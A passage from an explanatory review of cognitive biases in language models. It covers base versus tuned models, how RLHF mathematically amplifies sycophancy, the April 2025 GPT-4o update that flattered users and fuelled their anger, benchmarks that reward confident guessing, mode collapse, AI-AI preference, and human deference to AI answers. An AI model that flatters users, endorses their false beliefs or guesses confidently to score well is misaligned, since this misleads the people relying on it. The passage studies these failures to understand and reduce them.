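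- The **certainty effect** is an excessive preference for a sure thing. People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. This is inconsistent under expected utility theory, because multiplying both chances by four cannot change which option is better.
- **Belief bias** means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion but is not a valid argument.

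For the first two biases, the score measures how much more often a model picks the favoured option when the trigger is present. For belief bias, it measures how much more accurately the model judges arguments when common knowledge supports the right verdict than when the arguments use invented words. Each cell shows the score before and after tuning, which for GPT-3 included RLHF.

| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral 7B |
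|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper option | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy favouring the dearer option | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

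The certainty effect and belief bias rose in all three model families, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results are less consistent. Tuned T5 already chose the more expensive product nearly every time, so a decoy could only make it choose that product less often.

A base model can get a low bias score even if it reasons badly. In the decoy test, GPT-3 almost always picked whichever option came last. A model that guesses whether arguments are valid will score about zero for belief bias, because its guesses don't depend on what the arguments say. When Itzhak and colleagues showed the base models a few unrelated examples of the answer format, most scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. Mistral, at least, seems to have had this tendency before tuning.

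### Swapping the training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the influence of the base model from that of the instruction data. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose official tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. For belief bias on valid arguments, for example, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

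They first measured how much chance affects the results. They finetuned each base model three times on its usual instruction data, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. They then scored the models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Some scores varied a lot between runs. The three OLMo models scored 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60 for framing, and −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias. Testing a single finetuned model can therefore mislead researchers about a dataset's effect. The averages over three runs were more informative, but they still correlated with the official models' scores at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

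Next, the researchers swapped the datasets. They finetuned OLMo on Flan, the task collection normally used for T5, and T5 on Tulu-2, the conversation collection normally used for OLMo, again with three seeds each. They treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points. The points should cluster by instruction data if that data determined the biases, and by base model if the base model did.

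The base model mattered more than the instruction data. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, while sharing instruction data made them only about 4% closer. An algorithm divided the models into two groups using more detailed scores, with no information about how each model was made, and sorted all but two by base model. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned.

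An 11% difference is still modest, and the groups overlapped heavily. The experiment also can't show that the pretraining text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. It may understate the effect of finetuning, because the researchers saved computing power by training a relatively small set of added weights and using only part of Flan. Their T5 models finetuned on Flan averaged 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments, far below the official version's 0.50. The Llama 2 and Mistral models avoid this problem because their developers finetuned them fully.

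### How both findings could be true

The 2024 study examined how much bias changes when a base model becomes an assistant, while the 2025 study examined why assistants differ in their biases. If tuning strengthens the tendencies a base model already has, bias scores will rise after tuning, but the pattern of biases will still depend on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues suggest something like this in the 2025 paper, where they distinguish a model's latent biases from those that appear in its answers.

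This explanation seems to fit some biases better than others. Qwen's base model already showed anchoring, and tuning strengthened it from 11% to 14% of the range for low numbers and from 13% to 20% for high ones. In Llama, tuning strengthened anchoring for low numbers but weakened it for high ones.

Misleading cues affected base models much less than tuned ones. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added cues such as a user's wrong suggestion or a fake earlier reply to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer that the cue favoured. The Llama base model switched 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. In four of the five model families, the base model switched less than 4% as often as the tuned one.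 A base model that gets fewer questions right has fewer chances to switch, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a hidden form of this tendency by testing whether a base model's internal activity could predict which cues would mislead its tuned version. After controlling for the questions themselves, they found only a weak signal, which was strongest for direct suggestions from the user. So for most of these cues, tuning seems to do more than reveal an existing bias.

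Saved copies of a model from different stages of training provide more direct evidence. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the OLMo 2 and Pythia models acquired social stereotypes mainly early in pretraining. By contrast, *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a preference for harmless options appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct only when it trained on pairs of better and worse chat replies. A related reasoning model went through the same stages but didn't acquire the preference, probably because its pairs differed in the quality of their reasoning instead.

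The line between pretraining and tuning is also blurring. The exception in Gupta's study was Qwen2.5-7B, whose base model followed cues more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the result, though they couldn't test it.

### Do models amplify human bias?

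In their commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that cleaner training text would not be enough to fix models' biases. They say models exaggerate human biases, develop new ones, and often become more biased with each generation.

Most of their evidence is about social prejudice. Of the five studies they cite for the claim that models amplify bias, three concern prejudice about dialects, faces and demographic groups, and one of those three tested image generators rather than language models. The other two are Cheung and colleagues' study of moral decisions and a study of cognitive dissonance (shifting one's attitudes to fit one's own earlier behaviour) in GPT-4o. All the studies they cite for biases growing from one generation of models to the next concern social groups or judgements of faces. For reasoning, there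 is evidence of the opposite trend, since Bini and colleagues found that newer models answered questions about probability more rationally.

The evidence on whether models exaggerate human reasoning errors is mixed. Cheung and colleagues found a larger yes–no bias in models than in people, but attributed it to fine-tuning rather than to the pretraining text. For anchoring, Huang, Bie and colleagues compared 11 models with earlier results from people, who typically shift their estimates by 40 to 60% of the distance between a low and a high anchor. Two models' estimates shifted more than this, four were within the human range and five shifted less, including GPT-4o at 34% and DeepSeek-R1 at 28%. In Kraishan's study, framing shifted models' answers in the opposite direction from people's.

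A model can be more biased than its training text even if it has learned the text perfectly. Suppose 60% of the answers to a question in the text are biased. A model that picks answers in proportion to their probabilities will give the biased answer 60% of the time, but a model that always picks the likeliest answer will give it every time. Cleaning the text until only 55% of the answers were biased would not change the second model's answer, while getting the share below half would remove its bias entirely. The two reasoning studies cited by Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare models with people, not with the training text, so we can't tell from them whether this is happening.

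## Which biases does training for approval and high scores create?

Developers train assistants to give answers that earn high scores, based on either people's preferences or a test. If the score also rewards something other than accuracy, training will strengthen that too. Sycophancy is the clearest case, because researchers have worked out mathematically how it grows.

### From raters' choices to a reward

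Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a user's message contains a false belief. In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a reward *r*. The developer fits these rewards so that the gap between two of them matches how often raters choose one answer over the other. In the most common version,

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

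If A and B have equal rewards, people choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time.

The reward reflects what raters chose, whatever their reasons. If they tend to choose answers that agree with the user, agreement earns reward even when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that raters favour answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Raters may prefer agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

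Raters can choose agreement more often than correction and still produce a reward that favours correction on average. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat corrections 65% of the time, while the other 20% are so fawning that they win only 5% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 53% of comparisons. A win rate of 65% corresponds to a reward gap of +0.62, and a win rate of 5% to a gap of −2.94. The less common but larger negative gaps outweigh the positive ones, so the average gap is 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94 = −0.09.

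### How training amplifies agreement

The developer next adjusts the model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward. At β = 0 the model stays the same, and at a high β the best-rewarded answers take most of the probability.

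Now divide the possible answers into those that endorse the user's false belief and those that do not. The probability of agreement rises by

p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

- p₁ is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief, and p₀ is the share that do not.
- m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among the others.
- Z is the average over all answers, p₁m₁ + p₀m₀.

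Agreement grows if agreeing answers get more weight on average than other answers, and it can grow most when the starting model is undecided.

Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers agree, that agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction 0, and that β = 1. Then m₁ = e ≈ 2.72, m₀ = 1 and Z ≈ 1.52. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72/1.52 ≈ 0.24, from 30% to about 54%. At β = 2, it reaches 76%.

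A model that starts out sure of the right answer is much safer, because training has few agreeing answers to strengthen. If only 1% of its answers agree, p₁p₀ is about 0.01 instead of 0.21, and agreement rises only to about 2.7% at β = 1. But training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀ wherever the model starts, so with these rewards even the confident model would agree half the time at a β of about 4.6.

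Harder optimisation can also reduce sycophancy. Suppose instead that one correction in ten is excellent and earns a reward of 3, while the others still earn 0. Corrections then average 0.3, well below the 1 that agreement earns, and at β = 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. But as β increases, e^(βr) grows faster for higher rewards, so at β = 2 the excellent corrections make up most responses and agreement falls to 7%.

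### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They used questions such as whether muscle can turn into fat, each followed by the user's wrong guess. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and correction had the higher average on the majority.

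The researchers next tested whether this difference predicts behaviour. A second model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic when the reward favoured agreement, and less likely when it favoured correction. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

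The evidence has some weaknesses. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for warm or assertive writing. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of accuracy, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

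Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀)/β)

In the first example, m₁/m₀ = e^β, so λ = 1. This exactly cancels the extra reward for agreement, so the model still agrees 30% of the time, as it did at the start. This method changes the trained model less than any other way to stop training from increasing agreement, but it doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was already there.

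The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. Agreement can be subtle, as when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user. A model in training may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar signal from the reward and found less sycophancy in the highest-scoring answers.

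### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits the theory well, since people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. But OpenAI described its explanation as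 an early assessment, and neither statement reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Measuring whether people like a model is a poor test for sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to please them. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

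Sycophancy probably still varies between 2026 models. In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, a user's wrong suggestion misled GPT-5.6 Sol but not three Claude models, though sycophancy may not be the only reason. The experiment didn't measure how often these models give in to users in ordinary conversation.

### Confident guessing

Test scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods confidently partly because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know".

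The falsehoods themselves begin in pretraining. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only memorise the date, and it may fail to if the date appears just once in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

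Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", however small its chance of being right. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it admits what it doesn't know, it scores 60 and makes no false statements. Guessing raises its score to 64 on average, but also produces an average of 36 false statements.

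Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing made-up facts.

Their proposed fix is to put a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

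p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At t = 0.5 the deduction is 1 point, and the guessing model above drops from 64 points to 28, while the honest one keeps its 60. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points.

This argument shows what the scoring rewards but doesn't establish how much the scoring has changed the models. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. A benchmark affects a model only if the developer trains on similar tasks or uses the scores to choose between versions. Post-training also removes some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

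Human raters may encourage the same bias as the benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and argues that reward models inherit this preference. If so, changing the benchmarks would solve only part of the problem.

Whatever the cause, a model's wording is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a reader who distrusted only hedged answers would have missed 75.3% of the errors, because those answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were still wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%). When a question left out something essential, such as the person or place it referred to, the models sometimes asked for clarification. When they answered instead, they first stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 27 of 471 cases.

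### A preference for the familiar

Many requests have no single right answer. Hundreds of jokes would satisfy someone who asks for one about coffee, but a model may tell the same few again and again. Researchers call this mode collapse. It counts as a bias if the model is expected to match the range of answers people would give, or if it was explicitly asked to choose at random.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of it to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair were equally correct, but raters tended to find the more predictable one more helpful. They measured predictability by the probability that a base model gave to the text, and two different base models produced similar results.

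They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, where α is the strength of the typicality bias. Multiplying by e^(βr), as in the sycophancy calculation, then has a simple effect on answers that are equally useful:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + αβ)

(Zhang and colleagues define β the other way up, so their exponent is 1 + α/β.)

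Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With an exponent of 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. With an exponent of 4, the model tells the first joke 94% of the time and almost never tells the third. Small differences in familiarity cause this shift, even though no rater thought the third joke was worse than the others.

The pairs of answers are good evidence that raters have this bias, but they don't show how much variety the bias removes. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimates (0.57 and 0.65) can't be used in it directly.

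Other studies support the idea that post-training is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu, who found that training on example responses preserved variety but direct preference optimisation reduced it. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when they should have chosen evenly between options, and links this failure to instruction-focused post-training.

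Models seem to retain the variety even when their usual answers don't show it. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models repeatedly gave answers like California and Texas. When asked for a list of states with probabilities, they gave probabilities that closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. In creative writing, asking for several answers with their probabilities made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly.

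However, raters' tastes can't explain every repetitive habit. Language models write many stories about someone called Elias and a lighthouse. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The model may have copied those stories. Models' answers also aren't always too narrow, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that they can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

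### A taste for AI-written text

Language models also seem to favor text written by language models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a model. On average, the models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did.

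Models might choose AI-written descriptions because they are better, so it matters whether people choose them too. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the data in which every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Better quality is therefore an unlikely explanation for the models' preference in product descriptions.

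The evidence is weaker for scientific papers. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that human judges chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, while all but the smallest model chose them 70 to 82% of the time. The researchers called this result inconclusive because GPT-4 may have written better abstracts. The human judges were also a small group of research assistants rather than real customers or reviewers.

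Some models strongly tended to choose the first description, and others the second. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which stops this tendency from creating a false preference but can hide a real one. Suppose a model picks the first description in 80% of cases regardless of content, and in the other 20% picks the AI-written one 90% of the time. It will choose AI-written text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, which looks like a mild preference.

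Models' recognition of their own writing probably explains little of their preference for AI text. Żatuchin compared how often models chose their own descriptions with how often they chose those of other models, after allowing for differences in how appealing each writer was and how much each chooser liked AI text in general. The average advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Even the top of that range is far smaller than the 41-to-59-point gap between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions. So a seller who uses any popular model to write an advertisement may gain an advantage with buyers who use a different one.

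It is not clear that training for approval causes this preference. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite it as a new bias that is unlikely to come from the training data. But Żatuchin points to work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If predictability explains the preference, the training data could well matter, because it determines which text a model can predict easily. Post-training might then strengthen the effect by making models write in a similar, highly predictable style. To test this, researchers would need to run the experiment on the same models before and after post-training. The models in the study are also old, and newer ones may have different preferences.

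### Biases from a model's own early choices

A model can also develop a bias during a single task, with no further training. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to act as hiring consultants in an imaginary town. The residents came from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, so the models could not have learned stereotypes about them. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job and one applicant from each group, chose an applicant, and earned a point if that person did well.

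In the main experiment, every applicant had a 90% chance of doing well in every job. Even so, the models began to steer each group towards particular kinds of work. Suppose a model happens to choose a Tufa applicant as a janitor and earns a point. It then chooses another Tufa applicant for a cleaning job, who will probably succeed too. The model gets no evidence that the other groups would do just as well, because it never chooses them for this kind of work.

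People playing the same game also sorted the groups, but less strongly than the models did, and newer and larger models sorted them more strongly than older and smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results and pursue the stated goal more single-mindedly. Sticking with an early success loses no points in this game, since everyone is equally likely to succeed, but it harms the applicants, who end up with different jobs for no good reason.

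Lowering the chance of success to 10% gave models more reason to try other groups, and they sorted people less. GPT-4o's choices became about as even as random ones. But when Wu and colleagues used more realistic success rates, which varied from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o sorted people more again, though less than it had originally. Giving models relevant information about each applicant, such as age and education, generally reduced sorting more than irrelevant details such as hair colour did.

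Telling the models to be fair had a limited effect, and changing what earned points worked much better. Wu and colleagues added a bonus of 1/(1 + n) for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that type of job. After one Tufa janitor, another Tufa would earn 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 points on average, while someone from an untried group would earn 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. With this bonus, almost all the models spread jobs more evenly than random choice would have, and more evenly than people playing for the same bonus, but Gemini remained biased. If the groups really do differ in their chances of success, for example because of unequal education, the bonus may lead the model to pass over applicants who would have done better.

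## When do people adopt an AI's answer without checking it?

A biased answer does little harm if the person who asked for it notices the problem. Models often state errors without hedging, so the wording gives little warning and people have to check in some other way. Two series of experiments from 2026 measured how often people defer to wrong answers, adopting them with little or no checking. Other research, by contrast, finds that people make too little use of good advice.

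### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

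Participants with access to AI could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. For each question, a randomly chosen hidden instruction made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way. Participants could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it.

Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no access to an AI. The others opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave the AI's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Access to the AI raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not reliably less confident.

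In Study 2, participants had access to the AI on every question but one, which served as the comparison, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. Study 3 used the same kind of comparison, and about half of its participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer and learned after each question whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

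| Experiment | No AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The last two columns include questions on which people never opened the chat. For Study 2, these columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice, which makes the AI's effect look larger in that study.

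Time pressure lowered accuracy but didn't make people open the chat more often. Correct answers from the AI helped more when time was short. Frequent users with 30 seconds and a correct AI were 71% accurate, compared with 47% for people with unlimited time and no AI.

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected, from 20% to 42%. People also followed right answers slightly more often (92% instead of 88%), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of the AI. But the same people did much better without AI, and wrong AI answers lowered their accuracy by 19 points compared with having no AI. That is more than the 12-point drop among people without payment or feedback. The comparisons with having no AI are rough because each person answered only one question without it. Payment and feedback were also introduced together,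 so we can't tell which of them helped.

Across the three studies, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to do so. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust in AI would make them catch more errors.

### What "cognitive surrender" means

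Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both the person's intuition and their deliberate reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone uses a tool for a particular task, such as a calculator for a sum, and continues reasoning with the result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, adopts the term and distinguishes surrender from offloading by whether the output replaces the person's judgement or supports it.

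The experiments measured people's answers but not how much they scrutinised the AI's. When someone opened the chat and the AI was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender (73% of cases) and answering correctly as offloading (20%). In the remaining 7%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one. Surrender would therefore include anyone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing, or who already had the same wrong answer in mind.

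That second case was probably common, because the AI's mistakes were ones people tend to make by themselves. People without AI got 54% of the questions in Study 1 wrong. The 80% rate of following wrong answers therefore overstates how often the AI changed anyone's mind. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of its influence. If that whole fall came from the 53% of questions on which people opened the chat, the AI lowered accuracy on those questions by about 27 percentage points (14.3/0.53). This is still a large effect, but it is about a third of the 80% figure.

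### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit that they can't answer a question when an AI offers an answer. In five studies with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong.

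In Study 1a, some participants could send each question to the model, and the others had no AI. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with access to it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b replaced live requests with three saved model answers per question. In Study 1b, 44% of responses were "I don't know" without AI, compared with 3% with it.

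The next three studies added payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining had no effect on their pay. In Study 3, they saw a reminder of this at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request, as summaries now do in many search engines. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Study | Payment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
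|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Without payment, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. So the AI must have replaced some answers they would have got right, partly by guessing, as well as filling gaps in what they knew. Their scores were close to what they would have got by copying the AI every time. Copying would have scored about 6% or 11%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked a question about a football kit. The marking key accepted "white" for the kit, and one stored answer described it as white with dark blue trim. The key also accepted "green" for the turtle, which was one of the three stored answers to that question.

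People in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, confidence averaged 30 among people with no AI and 76 among people with access to it, even though those with access answered correctly about a third as often.

Payment made people more careful about using the AI. They asked for its answer on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In all three studies, payment raised the share of right answers among people with AI. It had only a small effect on how often people declined to answer by saying "I don't know", both with and without AI, and the large gap between the two groups remained. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage people to decline and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence that it did.

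That gap cost participants money in Study 2. Paid participants with AI got 17% of questions right and about 81% wrong, which works out to a loss of 38 cents over six questions. Participants without AI lost about 7 cents. Anyone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have lost nothing.

But given how sure they felt, the people with AI were right to answer. This payment scheme is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for language models, with a threshold of 50%, so answering pays whenever you are more likely to be right than wrong, and paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 74. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stays the same and the AI's answer makes people surer than they should be.

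### Is it a mistake to defer?

Following an adviser who is usually right is sensible, even though it means repeating the adviser's occasional mistakes. Participants in these experiments had used chatbots before and had probably received good answers to most of their questions. The experimenters then arranged for the AI to be wrong without telling them, so adopting its wrong answers doesn't show that they were careless.

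Checking also takes time and effort. Suppose an AI is right with probability *r*, a check catches a fraction *d* of its errors, an uncaught error costs *L*, and the check itself costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile only if

(1 − r) × d × L > c

Checking an AI's answer is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2 if the AI is right 95% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, and an error costs $50. The check isn't worth doing if it takes $3 worth of your time. If the AI is right only 90% of the time, the check is worth $4, so it is worth doing. In the unpaid conditions, participants gained no money from being right, so even a few seconds of checking might not have seemed worth it. They became more selective when they were paid for being right, as this argument predicts.

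Nor can experiments built on wrong advice show that AI does harm overall, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use. In fact, Shaw and Nave's own figures suggest a benefit. The AI in Study 1 was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it got about 51% of questions right on average, compared with 46% for people without it. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, access would help on average as long as the AI was right more than

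(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 36%

of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%. The threshold is this low partly because people often made the AI's mistakes anyway, so a wrong answer had less to spoil. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not in medicine or law.

Shaw and Nave accept much of this, writing that surrender is not inherently irrational and may even be optimal when the AI is statistically better. But some of their results are harder to explain as sensible delegation. Questions like the bat-and-ball problem are hard to solve but easy to check, since adding the two prices exposes the error. In Study 3, feedback after every question let people see that the AI was often wrong, yet when they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they still followed it 58% of the time, though with only seven questions they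 had little time to learn. Delegating well also requires some sense of when the adviser is likely to fail, but people were no less confident when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

Shaw and Nave randomized whether each AI answer was right or wrong, so they could measure how much good advice helps and how much bad advice hurts. Their design doesn't measure how often people get each kind in daily life, or how they treat an assistant they have used for months. The film studies show that people stop saying "I don't know" even when the AI has given them no real knowledge. Because the AI gave almost no good advice, these studies can't show whether people would tell good advice from bad. Neither team observed checking directly. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for the answer elsewhere, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help.

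Current models would also be wrong less often than the film questions suggest. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions, all three got Monica's car wrong but were often right about the rest. Deferring to better models should lead to fewer mistakes on average. But people also have less reason to check better models, and research on older automation found that people scrutinise a machine less as they come to trust it.

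### When people use advice too little

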